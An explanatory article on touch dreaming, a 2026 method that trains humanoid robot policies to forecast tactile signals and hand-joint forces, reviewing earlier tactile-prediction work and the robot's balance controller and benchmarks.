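# Touch dreaming: training humanoid robots to predict what their hands will feel

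## Why touch matters to a humanoid robot, and how such robots learn from demonstrations

Touch dreaming is a method for training humanoid robots to handle objects. The robot's control model learns to copy movements demonstrated by a person, and during training it must also predict the forces and touch signals that the hands are about to register. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Texas at Arlington posted the method as a preprint on 14 April 2026 and revised it on 27 April. They showed a humanoid fitting a T-shaped block into a matching base, shelving a book, folding a towel, squatting for a scoop to clean out a litter box, and carrying two cups of tea from a bar to a table. The press covered the work in mid-May. A summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, *Bosch, CMU AI boosts humanoid robot dexterity with touch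 prediction*, reported that success rates improved by over 90%. That is a relative gain, from about 33% of trials completed to about 63%.

Bosch, the world's largest supplier of car parts, has a commercial interest in robot hands. It leads the market in MEMS sensors, tiny mechanical devices built on silicon chips, which Bosch's *BCW 2026* (2026) presents as the key to a robot's sense of touch. In January 2026, Bosch and the German robot maker NEURA Robotics agreed to record movement data in Bosch plants with sensor suits and to write robot software together, according to *NEURA Robotics and Bosch Forge Partnership for Humanoid Robotics 'Made in Germany'* (2026). In June, the gripper manufacturer SCHUNK (2026) announced that it and Bosch would develop an industrial hand for many kinds of humanoid. Bosch still described itself then as a supplier to humanoid makers, not a maker. By August, it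 had confirmed that it would build humanoids under contract for the British firm Humanoid from 2027, at Bühl in the Black Forest, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bosch startet 2027 Produktion von Robotern im Schwarzwald* (2026). None of these announcements mentions touch dreaming.

### Why cameras are not enough

When a robot hand lowers a block into a slot with 3.5 mm of clearance, the fingers cover most of the block and the block covers the slot. Camera images then show little of what decides whether the block goes in. A block resting on the rim looks almost the same as one hovering a fraction of a millimetre above it. A rigid block looks the same whether the hand pushes lightly or hard. By the time a slipping grip is visible, the block has usually tilted too far to go in.

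Roboticists call a task like this contact-rich, meaning that its success depends on how the hand or tool presses, slides or fits against things. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning*, a survey by Nazari, Li and colleagues (2026), lists contact location, force, friction and compliance (how far a thing gives when pressed) among the quantities that are hard to infer reliably from vision, especially when something blocks the view. Lindahl (2024), writing for Carnegie Mellon, described the same obstacle in an account of NeuralFeels, a model that combines vision and touch to work out the shape and position of an object in a robot's hand. There is some direct evidence that combining the two senses helps. In work published in July 2025, Tohoku University reported that robot arms using both succeeded more often than those using conventional vision-based methods.

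Still, robots can do more with cameras alone than this argument might suggest. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a pair of low-cost arms to slot a battery and open a small condiment cup with 80–90% success. The arms had no touch sensors and were accurate only to 5–8 mm, but the policy compensated by using images from four webcams to correct its movements as it went. To keep the contact in view, the researchers mounted two of the webcams on the wrists and printed "see-through" fingers for the grippers. When a five-fingered hand closes around a block, however, its fingers hide the contact from the cameras.

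Opinions differ on how much robots can achieve this way. Benjie Holson, who devised a set of household challenges for humanoids, told Scientific American that robots had completed almost all of them in three months, though he had expected the hardest to take a year or more. He had chosen tasks that robots of the time could not do, and he described those robots as "vision-only, no touch" machines with simple grippers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, expects today's humanoids to fail at dexterous work no matter how much investors and technology companies spend on training them.

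Adding sensors to the fingers does not fully solve the problem either. Many of the robotics companies at the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2026 had five-fingered hands with touch sensing, but Fierce Sensors' *Delicate touch* found no dominant design among them. At a nearby Nvidia event, the reporter watched a humanoid open a small box, put a computer mouse inside, and drop the box while closing it. Robot skin also has far fewer sensors than human skin. Stefan Hartung, then chairman of Bosch, estimated that the human body has 4 million touch sensors and that four years of the world's sensor production would barely be enough to give 12,500 robots that many each. Because a robot has far fewer readings to work with, much depends on how its control model learns to use them.

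When a humanoid pushes on an object, it also has to keep its balance. An arm bolted to a bench can push on a stuck block without tipping, because the bench takes the load. If a 50 kg humanoid pushes forward at a height of one metre with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, the reaction at its hand tends to tip it backwards. To stay upright, it must shift the centre of pressure under its feet by the force times the height divided by its weight of 490 newtons, 20 × 1 / 490, or about 4 cm. A foot is long enough for that shift, provided the robot responds in time. When the block suddenly drops into place, the load disappears and the robot has to shift back.

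Movements of the body also disturb the hands. If the body leans by one degree at the ankles, a hand one metre up moves by about 17 mm, five times the clearance of the slot. Humanoids have become good at not falling. Lindahl (2025), in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, described robots at Carnegie Mellon that run a few steps when pushed and then return to standing. Those steps keep the robot upright but would ruin an insertion. This is why researchers treat loco-manipulation, handling objects while also walking, squatting or balancing, as a separate problem. The touch-dreaming team used a separately trained lower-body controller for the legs and waist, which left the model learning from demonstrations to determine where the hands and torso should go.

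### Copying a person

That model is a policy, a learned function that maps a robot's sensor readings to its next action. For the block, a policy might receive four kinds of input. Camera images give the general layout. Proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions and movements, gives the pose of the arm and fingers. The tactile signal comes from pressure sensors spread over the fingers and palm, and the hand-joint force is the force reported at each joint of the hand. These last two overlap but carry different information. When a corner of the block catches the rim, the tactile signal may show the pressure moving from the middle of a fingertip to its edge, while the hand-joint forces show how much load the finger joints are now under.

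Showing the robot what to do is easier than writing rules for all this, which would require an accurate model of how the block, fingers and slot push on one another. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records, many times a second, what the robot senses and what the person commands. Zhao and colleagues had operators move a small pair of "leader" arms by hand while a larger pair followed. The touch-dreaming team used a virtual-reality headset.

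The choice of what to record as the "action" affects what a robot can learn about force. Zhao and colleagues recorded the positions of the leader arms, which the operator moves, rather than those of the arms doing the work. When a working arm presses against an obstacle, it stops, but the operator can move the leader arm a little further, and the motor controller pushes harder as the gap between the two grows. The gap therefore reflects how hard the operator meant to press, so the policy could learn something about force without receiving force readings.

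Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to turn such recordings into a policy using ordinary supervised learning. For each recorded observation *o*, the policy outputs an action π(*o*), and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between that output and the action *a* that the person took, |*a* − π(*o*)|, averaged over the whole dataset. The method needs no reward signal, and the robot does not have to practise.

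The method's weakness appears when the robot starts to act on its own outputs. If the hand drifts one millimetre to the left of anywhere the operator held it, the policy receives a view that the recordings do not quite contain. Its next action is then likely to be slightly worse, and the view after that even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error. Skilled operators make few mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one.

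At 50 decisions a second, the rate Zhao and colleagues used, a ten-second insertion takes 500 decisions. If each decision has a one in a thousand chance of sending the robot somewhere it cannot recover from, the chance of getting through all 500 is roughly 0.999^500, or about 61%. The policy would fail about four times in ten, even though it would look almost perfect when scored one step at a time.

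One remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have an expert label each one with the right correction, but this is slow and awkward through a teleoperation rig. Another is to add noise during the demonstrations so that the operator has to recover from it. But in fine work the noise can ruin the task, for example by knocking the block away at the mouth of the slot.

### Action chunks, ACT and the Transformer

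Zhao and colleagues instead had the policy decide less often. Their method, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), predicts a short run of future actions, called an action chunk, in each decision. With chunks of 50 actions, the ten-second insertion takes only ten decisions, and under the same assumption the chance of success rises to 99%. This overstates the benefit, since fifty actions are harder to predict than one and the error per decision will rise, but chunking still improves the odds. Chunks also help the policy handle pauses in the demonstrations. An operator may hold the block still above the slot for half a second before lowering it. Every instant of that pause looks alike, so a policy that picks one action at a time can't tell from the current view when to move on. A chunk can include both the pause and the descent.

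The drawback is that a robot working through a chunk does not react to what happens partway through, such as contact with the rim. ACT reduces this problem by querying the policy at every step, so that the chunks overlap and several predictions exist for the same moment. It then averages them, giving the *i*-th prediction, counted from the oldest, a weight of exp(−*m* × *i*). With *m* at 0.1, a prediction made ten steps after the oldest one counts for about 37% as much. A smaller *m* lets new observations take effect sooner. Averaging makes the motion smoother, but querying the policy at every step takes extra computation while the robot runs.

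The Transformer in the name is the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It processes its input as tokens. In a language model, a token is a fragment of a word. In a robot policy, it is a list of numbers representing a piece of the input, such as a region of a camera image, the joint positions or the pressure on one finger. For each token, the network computes a relevance score against every other token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the tokens in those proportions. This lets it process very different kinds of signals in the same way. For example, a token for the thumb can draw on one from the wrist camera if that connection proved useful during training.

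ACT also has to handle differences in how people do the same task. If half the demonstrations approach the slot from the left and half from the right, a policy that averages the two may come straight down on the rim. During training, a second network (the encoder) compresses the recorded actions into a few numbers, *z*, that can capture how the operator did the task, and the policy receives *z* together with the observation. Such a compact encoding of a raw signal is called a latent. The training score adds the error in the actions to β times a penalty that keeps *z* near a standard bell curve around zero. When the robot acts, there are no recorded actions to read, so ACT discards the encoder and sets *z* to zero. Touch dreaming also uses a component that shapes what the policy learns during training but is absent when the policy runs.

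With this design, Zhao and colleagues taught their arms six tasks, some from as little as ten minutes of demonstrations, or 50 recordings. The method is still in use, even though the field moves fast. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), a study of robot control on a small onboard computer, puts ACT at roughly 52 million parameters and notes that it produces a whole chunk in a single pass through the network. Diffusion policies, the main alternative, refine each chunk through repeated rounds of denoising, and every round adds computation. In October, *EgoReveal* (2026) used ACT for a policy that directs a robot's gaze when something partly hides the object. Moving the camera can help with a blocked view, but no viewpoint shows how hard a finger is pressing. The touch-dreaming team used versions of ACT as the baseline in its own trials.

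Giving such a policy the tactile signal and the hand-joint forces along with the images does not guarantee that it will learn to make much use of them. Behavioral cloning scores the policy only on its actions, and for most of a demonstration, while the arm reaches and carries, the images are enough to predict what the operator did. The touch readings matter in a few brief moments and are nearly blank the rest of the time. Nazari and colleagues observe that current policies still rely mainly on vision and often treat touch as auxiliary, and that the sheer volume of visual data can dominate learning. Touch dreaming adds an auxiliary objective to training, an extra prediction task meant to shape what the network learns. From what it senses now, the policy must forecast the hand-joint forces and the latents of the tactile signal over the same short stretch of time as the action chunk. The robot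 does not use those forecasts when it acts.

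## Earlier work on predicting touch, 2018 to March 2026

In 2018, Roberto Calandra and colleagues taught a two-fingered gripper to judge its hold on an object before lifting it. Each finger carried a GelSight sensor, a pad of soft gel with a small camera behind it that films how the gel deforms. They trained a network on about 6,450 grasps. Given a camera image, the two gel images and a proposed adjustment, such as shifting the gripper or squeezing harder, the network predicted the probability that the adjusted grasp would hold. The robot scored a batch of candidate adjustments this way and carried out the best one. The network used touch only as an input and did not predict what the fingers would feel next.

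In a 2020 article in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, Michelle Lee and colleagues came closer to predicting touch itself. Their robot arm pushed pegs into holes, using a camera and a force sensor at the wrist. They first trained a network by self-supervised learning, in which the recordings supply the correct answers without human labelling. The network had to predict how the image would shift after the next movement and whether the arm would be in contact a moment later, a yes-or-no forecast of touch. It also had to tell whether an image and a force reading came from the same instant. A second network then learned the insertion by trial and error, using the first network's compact representation of the sensor data. As in touch dreaming, the arm did not use the predictions while it worked, but unlike touch dreaming, the method took two stages of training.

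### Predicting latents instead of raw readings

Raw pressure readings are an awkward target for a network that forecasts touch in more detail. Each reading is the sum of a signal *s*, which depends on the contact, and electronic noise *n*, which has variance σ² and can't be predicted from the robot's inputs. If the network outputs *ŝ*, its expected squared error is (*s* − *ŝ*)² + σ², and training can reduce only the first term. A large network can still lower the error on its training recordings by memorising their noise, but this leaves less capacity for predicting the contact.

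In joint-embedding prediction, a network predicts latents instead of raw data such as pixels. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta published a version for images, I-JEPA, in 2023. One encoder turns the visible part of a picture into latents. A predictor uses these to predict the latents that a second encoder, the target encoder, produces for the hidden parts. The error is the distance between the two sets of latents, so the network never has to reconstruct the picture. If the target encoder leaves the grain of a photograph out of its latents, the error doesn't increase when the predictor leaves it out too.

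If both encoders output the same constant for every picture, the error is zero but the latents are useless. I-JEPA guards against this by blocking the training signal from the target encoder. Instead, the target encoder's weights, θ′, are a moving average of the first encoder's weights, θ. After each step, θ′ becomes *m*θ′ + (1 − *m*)θ. With *m* at 0.996, for example, θ′ moves 0.4% of the way towards θ at each step. The predictor's target therefore changes slowly, and in practice the latents stay informative, though no theorem guarantees it.

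V-JEPA 2, from 2025, applied the same idea to more than a million hours of video. Its developers then trained another model on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the latents that would follow an action, and robot arms used those predictions to plan simple pick-and-place movements. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the preprint that introduced touch dreaming, cites both models as grounds for forecasting in latent space. With touch, however, an encoder that drops noise may also drop faint signals, such as the first tremor of a slipping object.

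### Forecasts inside the policy, June to December 2025

*ViTacFormer* (Heng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applied touch forecasting to two five-fingered hands mounted on robot arms. Its policy extends ACT, the action-chunking method from 2023. At each decision, the policy predicts the forces and torques that the ten fingertips will register, then generates the action chunk from its other inputs and this forecast, so the robot depends on the forecast while it acts.

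ViTacFormer needs no separate pretraining for touch, but its training has to follow a particular order. Early touch forecasts are poor, and a policy that receives poor forecasts cannot learn how touch relates to action. The policy therefore receives the true future touch from the recording for the first 75% of training. For the last 25%, it receives its own imperfect forecasts, because a working robot has no recording of future touch.

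Heng and colleagues ran ten trials on each of four tasks: inserting a peg with 0.5 mm of clearance, unscrewing a cap, wiping a vase and turning a page. ViTacFormer succeeded in 38 of the 40 trials, ACT with touch as a plain extra input in 20, and ACT without touch in 13. Adding touch to ACT therefore brought 7 more successes, and ViTacFormer brought another 18. Those 18 can't all be credited to forecasting, because ViTacFormer also combines camera and touch signals in a new way. When the researchers removed only the forecast, the robot often lost contact with the vase or pressed on it unevenly. On a longer task, making a hamburger in 11 stages, the full policy finished without human help 70% of the time, against 10% for ACT with touch.

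In *ImplicitRDP* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, December 2025), the policy learns to predict a quantity derived from force, but the robot discards that prediction and carries out only the action. The method also needs no separate pretraining for touch. Its hardware is simpler than ViTacFormer's, with a single arm and a force sensor at the wrist.

The quantity is a "virtual target", a point displaced from the hand's real position as if the contact were a spring. If the hand is at *x* and the sensor measures a force *f*, the virtual target is *x* + *f*/*k*, where *k* is the stiffness of the imagined spring. Chen and colleagues made *k* fall as the force rises. For forces up to 0.5 newtons, which are mostly sensor noise, *k* is 10,000 newtons per metre and the target moves by at most 0.05 mm. At 5 newtons, *k* is 200 and the target moves by 25 mm. Real contact therefore adds far more to the training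 error than noise, which adds almost nothing. The virtual target is also in the same coordinates as the robot's actions, unlike raw force readings.

The choice of prediction target made a large difference. With no extra prediction task, the policy flipped a thin phone box upright and toggled a circuit breaker in 6 of 20 trials each. Predicting raw force raised these to 8 and 10, while predicting the virtual target raised both to 18. This is good evidence that a prediction the robot never uses can improve its behaviour, and that a poorly chosen one may help only a little.

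ImplicitRDP's policy also reads the force sensor ten times a second and adjusts its actions within a chunk, while the camera view refreshes only every 0.6 seconds. When Chen and colleagues removed these quick adjustments and kept the virtual target, the policy still toggled the breaker in 15 of 20 trials but flipped the box in only 4. Flipping the box takes a steady push, and any trial in which the force exceeded 14 newtons counted as a failure. A policy that cannot respond until the next chunk may press too hard for over half a second, and learning to predict force did not make up for that delay.

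DreamTacVLA, posted later the same month, returned to forecasts that the robot uses as it acts. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes images and instructions and outputs actions. *Learning to Feel the Future* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the model's procedure "Think–Dream–Act". The policy first drafts an action from what the robot senses, with zeros in place of a touch forecast. A small network then uses the draft and the current touch latent to forecast the touch latent some steps later. The policy runs again with the forecast in place of the zeros and produces the action that the robot carries out. If the draft would jam a plug against the edge of its socket, the forecast can reflect this before it happens.

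This design does need touch pretraining. Ye and colleagues adapted V-JEPA 2 to images from a gel-based fingertip sensor and trained it on unlabelled touch sequences. They then froze it so that its latents could serve as fixed targets for the forecasts. Their dataset held 2 million touch images, and about 80% of its demonstrations came from simulation, partly because real gel sensors wear out. The policy learned only from real demonstrations, 100 per task.

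It also had to learn where on the object the touch came from. The researchers used the robot's joint angles to find the patch of each camera image that shows the fingertip. They then trained the network to give the touch reading and the matching patch similar latents, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. On four real tasks, with 100 trials per task in each of three runs, the average success rate was 54.7% with this alignment alone, 71.0% with forecasting alone, and 84.1% with both. ACT with touch as an extra input reached 47.0%. ViTacFormer and ImplicitRDP were tested with far fewer trials, so these gaps are less likely to be due to chance. The policy runs twice for every action, which adds delay. Ye and colleagues ran the loop at 50 Hz but name this delay as a limit for faster control.

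### World models with touch, February and March 2026

A world model predicts the result of an action, so that a robot can compare actions before carrying one out. World models have been used to predict touch since at least 2019. Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visuo-Tactile World Models* that each of the early ones served a single task and few combined touch with vision. They trained one model on eight tasks, using a robot hand with a touch sensor on each of four fingertips.

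The model takes latents for the camera view and the fingertips, together with a proposed movement, and predicts the latents one step later. It then uses that prediction to predict the following step. To plan, the robot samples many sequences of actions and predicts where each one leads. It keeps those whose final camera latent is closest to the latent of a goal picture, samples again near them, and repeats until the sequences converge. The predictions therefore determine what the robot does, although touch is not directly part of the comparison with the goal. The touch encoder is pretrained, but the researchers found it useful to train it further because sensors vary in manufacture and their gel wears.

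Touch helps most clearly when the camera view is ambiguous. In one test, a robot hand made a wiping motion just above a cloth without touching it. A model trained on vision alone predicted that the cloth would shift and crumple, while the model with touch predicted that it would barely move. Across five tasks, adding touch brought the predicted paths of moving objects about 33% closer to the recorded ones. Plans carried out on the real robot succeeded up to 35% more often with touch, but each task had five trials, so the result of a single run could change that figure considerably.

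Higuera and colleagues' robot carried out each plan without correcting it on the way. *OmniVTA* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, March 2026) combined forecasts with fast correction. A slow part of the system forecasts touch and produces an action chunk, giving more weight to touch or to vision depending on how likely contact is. A fast part compares the forecast with the fingertip sensor readings and adjusts the action 60 times a second. If the system forecasts that an eraser will press evenly on a board but the sensors show the pressure fading, it can correct the action before the chunk ends. The full system beat a version without the fast corrections, and Zheng and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods in all six kinds of task they tried, from wiping to assembly.

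OmniVTA also needs its own touch pretraining, for which the team assembled 21,879 recordings of 86 tasks. Meaningful contact takes up 67% of an average recording when the robot adjusts an object in its grip, but only 27% when it cuts something. A network that gives every moment equal weight would spend most of a cutting recording learning to forecast the absence of meaningful contact. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiplied the forecasting error by how fast the touch signal was changing at each spot, and added another term weighted by the signal's strength.

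In *VTAM*, Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) avoided separate touch pretraining by treating the gel sensor as a third camera. They took a network pretrained on ordinary video and trained it further on their task demonstrations to predict the next frames from two cameras and the gel sensor. A second network learned to generate actions from the first one's internal features, so the first network still runs while the robot acts. To encode the gel images, they chose an encoder that learns by reconstructing its input, arguing that encoders built to recognise objects often discard the fine surface detail that reveals shear and slip.

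VTAM picked up and placed a potato chip in 90% of trials, and succeeded at 85% of cucumber-peeling motions and 95% of whiteboard-wiping trials. In the second stage of training, the network had to predict a "virtual force" along with each action. Yuan and colleagues computed this force from the gel images, using the average sideways movement of the gel's surface to represent shear and its outward spread to represent pressure. Without this extra task, success on the chips fell from 90% to 10%, because the network came to rely on the camera images even though its features included touch. Chen and colleagues describe the same failure, which researchers call modality collapse. In both cases, training the network to predict something about force while it learned to act did much to prevent the problem.

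### Brooks's argument about missing touch data

All of these methods need recordings that include touch. In 2025, Brooks argued that the humanoid industry was not making such recordings and would therefore fail at dexterity. Figure and Tesla had both announced that they would train their humanoids on video of people at work. Other groups used teleoperation, but their operators had little or no sense of what the robot's hands were touching.

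Brooks argues that the data behind speech recognition, image labelling and language models were never raw, although enthusiasts credit these successes of machine learning to large networks and raw data. Engineers had spent decades developing ways to capture sound and pictures, transmit them, and replay them to a person far away, which meant working out what a human ear or eye needs. Learning systems inherited that work. Nothing similar exists for touch, which no one can yet store and play back to somebody else. Brooks therefore calls it "probably dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity anyway.

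To show why touch matters, Brooks cites experiments by Roland Johansson at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks also doubts that a policy, which goes straight from sensing to action, is the right thing to learn. He suggests that people seem to follow a plan of subtasks and use touch to adjust it as they go.

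Demonstrations recorded with touch sensors answer the first part of this by supplying the missing recordings, and ViTacFormer's results show that a policy can learn from as few as 50 of them per task. Brooks would be unlikely to object, since he praises an MIT project that recorded touch from a robot hand attached to the operator's hand and says some academic experiments are promising.

These systems do not capture the full richness of human touch. ViTacFormer's policy receives three forces and three torques from each of ten fingertips, 60 numbers at a time, and nothing from the palms. The systems also cannot replay touch properly. ViTacFormer's operators saw contact as an overlay in a virtual-reality headset and had to imagine how it felt. Some of OmniVTA's demonstrators could feel some of the resistance because they moved the arm by hand or held the gripper themselves. But OmniVTA's recordings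 cover four makes of touch sensor, and touch has no agreed format like those for sound and images. Using learned touch encoders is a bet that a network can learn the front end that Brooks thinks people must engineer.

OmniVTA does a modest version of the planning Brooks describes. It plans a chunk of actions and uses touch to correct them as it carries them out, but it does not choose among subtasks. Brooks's evidence, however, concerns people. The match experiment shows how much a human hand loses without fingertip sensation, though a robot might manage some of the same tasks by other means.

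### Whole bodies without touch, and touch without a body

Every touch-forecasting system described so far uses arms on a fixed base. Niu and colleagues compared ten earlier systems for teaching humanoids to handle objects and found the same split between work on humanoids and work on touch prediction. In the table, touch sensing means the robot has touch sensors, and touch modelling means the policy also learns to represent or predict their signals. The last row is the team's policy, the Humanoid Transformer with Touch Dreaming (HTD).

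| System | Control of the hands | Whole body | Touch sensing | Touch modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniH2O, HumanPlus, Mobile-TeleVision, AMO, HumDex | every finger | yes | no | no |
| TWIST2, SONIC | open or close only | yes | no | no |
| Humanoid UMI | gripper | yes | no | no |
| ViTac Humanoid | every finger | no | yes | no |
| ViTacFormer | every finger | no | yes | yes |
| HTD | every finger | yes | yes | yes |

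Eight of the ten earlier systems control the whole body but have no touch sensing, and the other two have touch sensing but don't control the legs. Liang Heng is the first author of both ViTacFormer and HumDex, but neither system combines touch sensing with whole-body control. Niu and colleagues chose the table's columns, and tables like this tend to show their makers' system as the only one with every feature. The table also can't show that combining the two makes a robot better at anything, which takes trials. The gap still matters in practice, because the training data for an arm on a bench contain no examples of touch while a robot squats or leans.

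Niu and colleagues also criticize earlier methods of forecasting touch for using separate pretraining, separate world models, forecasts that must pass through several stages before the robot can act, and hand-designed targets that suit only one kind of sensor. Few methods have all of these drawbacks. ViTacFormer and VTAM need no separate touch pretraining, and ImplicitRDP already discards its prediction when the robot acts. But ImplicitRDP's virtual target depends on a hand-chosen formula and thresholds for a force sensor at the wrist, and such a formula seems hard to write for pressure readings spread over ten fingers and two palms. Touch dreaming instead uses learned tactile targets, which are latents from a slowly updated copy of the policy's own touch encoder, and it predicts the hand-joint forces directly. To train such a policy, the team first needed demonstrations that recorded the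 whole body, every finger and the sense of touch together, which none of the ten earlier systems could have recorded.

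## The robot, its balance controller and the recorded demonstrations

Niu and colleagues recorded their demonstrations on a humanoid with a two-lens camera in its head and a camera on each wrist. The two lenses view the scene from slightly different positions, which gives some information about depth, and the wrist cameras stay close to the hands as they work. Each five-fingered hand measures the force at each joint and, separately, provides a tactile signal of 1,062 pressure readings.

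Those readings come from 17 regions of the hand. Each of the four fingers has three regions (the tip, the top and the side facing the palm), which together give 185 readings. The thumb has a fourth region in the middle and gives 210 readings, and the palm is a single region with 112. That makes 4 × 185 + 210 + 112 = 1,062 per hand, or 2,124 for the pair. A human hand has about 16 times as many receptors for light touch as one robot hand has readings. ViTacFormer's policy used only 60 numbers. The touch-dreaming policy encodes each finger and the palm separately.

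Niu and colleagues don't name the robot or the hand. *A Humanoid Visual-Tactile-Action Dataset for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Kwon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand with the same number of sensors, the RH56-DFX from Inspire Robotics. That makes it a likely candidate, but other hands could have the same number. Each sensor on the RH56-DFX returns a value between 0 and 4,095.

Kwon and colleagues also tested how much it helps to have so many sensors. They teleoperated a humanoid as it handled a towel and a sponge, pressing hard in some recordings and lightly in others. They then reduced the 2,124 readings to 42, to imitate a simpler sensor glove. When they plotted the full readings on a two-dimensional map that places similar ones together, the four conditions formed separate clusters. With 42 readings, the conditions were hard to tell apart. Yet ACT policies trained on the full and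 the reduced signals predicted the recorded actions about equally well, which suggests that behavioral cloning made little use of the extra detail. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the size and noise of the full signal, which make training harder.

### How the lower-body controller learned to balance

The lower-body controller was built first, because both the human operator and the finished policy depend on it. It is also a policy, but it uses no cameras or touch sensors. It takes commands for forward and sideways speed, turning rate, torso height, and the torso's pitch (leaning forward or back), roll (leaning sideways) and yaw (twisting relative to the hips). It also receives the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the positions and speeds of the lower-body joints, and its own previous output. From these it produces 15 target joint positions, six for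 each leg and three for the waist.

The team trained the balance controller in simulation in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" policy learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions, receiving a score called the reward, and becoming more likely to repeat the actions that score well. For most of the commanded quantities, the reward has the form exp(−*e*²/σ²), where *e* is the difference between the commanded and actual values and σ sets the tolerance. An error of zero gives 1, and an error equal to σ gives about 0.37. Of the six terms of this kind, pitch has a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 1, so perfect tracking scores 6.5 per step. A fall subtracts 200, equal to the reward for about 31 steps of perfect tracking, and ends the run, so the robot can't collect any more reward.

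Some of the other reward terms suit a robot that works with its hands. One gives a bonus when both feet stay on the ground while the commanded speed and turning rate are close to zero. Without it, the controller might learn to balance by stepping, which would spoil an insertion. Another rewards keeping the centre of gravity above the midpoint between the ankles. It has the form exp(−*d*²/0.2²), where *d* is the offset in metres, so the robot can lean a little and lose almost none of the bonus. An offset of 4 cm reduces it by 4%, and an offset of 20 cm reduces it by 63%.

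The teacher also received two yes-or-no signals showing whether each foot was touching the ground. A simulator supplies these exactly, but the team did not assume the real robot would have them, so in the second stage a "student" policy learned to copy the teacher without them. The student instead received two time steps of past readings, which can reveal some of the same information. For example, if a leg joint suddenly slows down, the foot has probably landed.

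The student controlled the simulated robot during this stage. At every step, the teacher computed the 15 joint targets it would have chosen in the same situation, and training reduced the squared difference between the student's targets and the teacher's. When the student made a mistake and began to tip over, it received the teacher's correction for that posture. This is the expert-labelling remedy for compounding error, and it is practical here because a simulated teacher can label millions of steps.

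The controller also had to keep the robot balanced while its arms moved, although it does not control them. During training, the team replayed human arm movements from AMASS, a motion-capture library, after adapting them to the robot's arms. These movements shifted the robot's weight and twisted its torso, so the legs had to compensate. Some evidence supports using human movements. In *AMO*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a similar controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, with the same 15 joint targets and a teacher and student. When they replaced the recorded arm movements with random ones, the standing robot's speed error nearly tripled, from 0.047 to 0.139 metres per second, although it held its yaw slightly better.

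Niu and colleagues also varied the simulated physics so that the controller would not rely on one exact floor or body weight. They changed the mass of the robot's base by up to 5 kg in either direction, varied the friction under its feet, and added noise to its sensor readings. They do not list forces on the hands among these variations.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, consider such forces essential. They argue that when a design combines learned leg control with arms positioned by geometric calculation, as the touch-dreaming robot does, the arms compensate for a load too late. FALCON trains a leg policy and an arm policy together while gradually increasing simulated forces on the hands. When a real G1 walked with 1.2 kg in each hand, its arms missed their target angles by more than four times as much with conventional arm control as with FALCON. Its walking was about equally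 accurate in both cases, but both versions used a leg policy trained with forces on the hands.

This weakness matters less for cups of tea and a towel than for carts and heavy doors. The operator can also correct for it while recording. If the arms sag under a book, the operator can aim a little higher, and the demonstration then includes that correction.

### How accurately the robot follows commands

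Niu and colleagues compared their controller with AMO and FALCON by running each in 4,096 parallel simulations for 500 steps. The table gives the average error and its standard deviation, with angles converted from radians to degrees.

| Error in | Touch-dreaming controller | AMO | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.142 ± 0.057 | 0.178 ± 0.064 | 0.164 ± 0.031 |
| Turning rate (degrees/s) | 10.3 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 1.8 | 10.7 ± 1.5 |
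| Torso height (cm) | 2.8 ± 4.4 | 5.7 ± 8.1 | 13.0 ± 0.8 |
| Torso yaw (degrees) | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 8.8 ± 3.1 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |
| Torso pitch (degrees) | 2.8 ± 10.3 | 8.7 ± 7.2 | not tracked |
| Torso roll (degrees) | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 4.2 ± 2.6 | not tracked |

The new controller has the lowest error on five of the six measures, and AMO does better on turning rate. FALCON has no entries for pitch and roll because its commands cover only height and waist yaw. FALCON was built to handle forces on the hands, and the benchmark did not test this, since Niu and colleagues mention no such forces.

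Until someone repeats the comparison with AMO, it is weak evidence that the new controller is better. Niu and colleagues write that they ran each rival controller from its public code. But their errors for AMO in speed, yaw, pitch and roll match the ones Li and colleagues published for a walking robot to all four decimal places, which a fresh run would be unlikely to do. AMO's turning-rate error, 0.1540 radians per second, has the same digits as its yaw error, and Li and colleagues reported no turning-rate error. Li and colleagues also reported a height error of 1.8 cm, while Niu and colleagues give 5.7 cm. The lower figure would put AMO ahead of the new controller on that measure. Some of the table may still come from new runs, since it includes standard deviations that Li and colleagues did not publish.

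The standard deviation of the pitch error is almost four times the average, which happens when most errors are tiny and a few are very large. For example, if 95% of the errors were 0.5 degrees and the other 5% were 46 degrees, the average would be 2.8 degrees and the standard deviation 9.9. Niu and colleagues trace the large errors to a small number of difficult commands, such as a deep forward lean combined with a low torso, where the controller is less accurate because it has to keep the robot from falling. These commands matter in the trials because the robot has to squat to reach the litter scoop on the ground.

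Even the smaller errors matter for the T-shaped slot. If the average roll error of 0.9 degrees came from the whole body leaning at the ankles, it would move the hands by several times the slot's clearance. The error is probably smaller when the robot stands still, since the average includes walking. But the controller can't place a hand accurately enough for the insertion on its own, so the operator, and later the policy, has to correct the hand's position using the cameras and other sensors.

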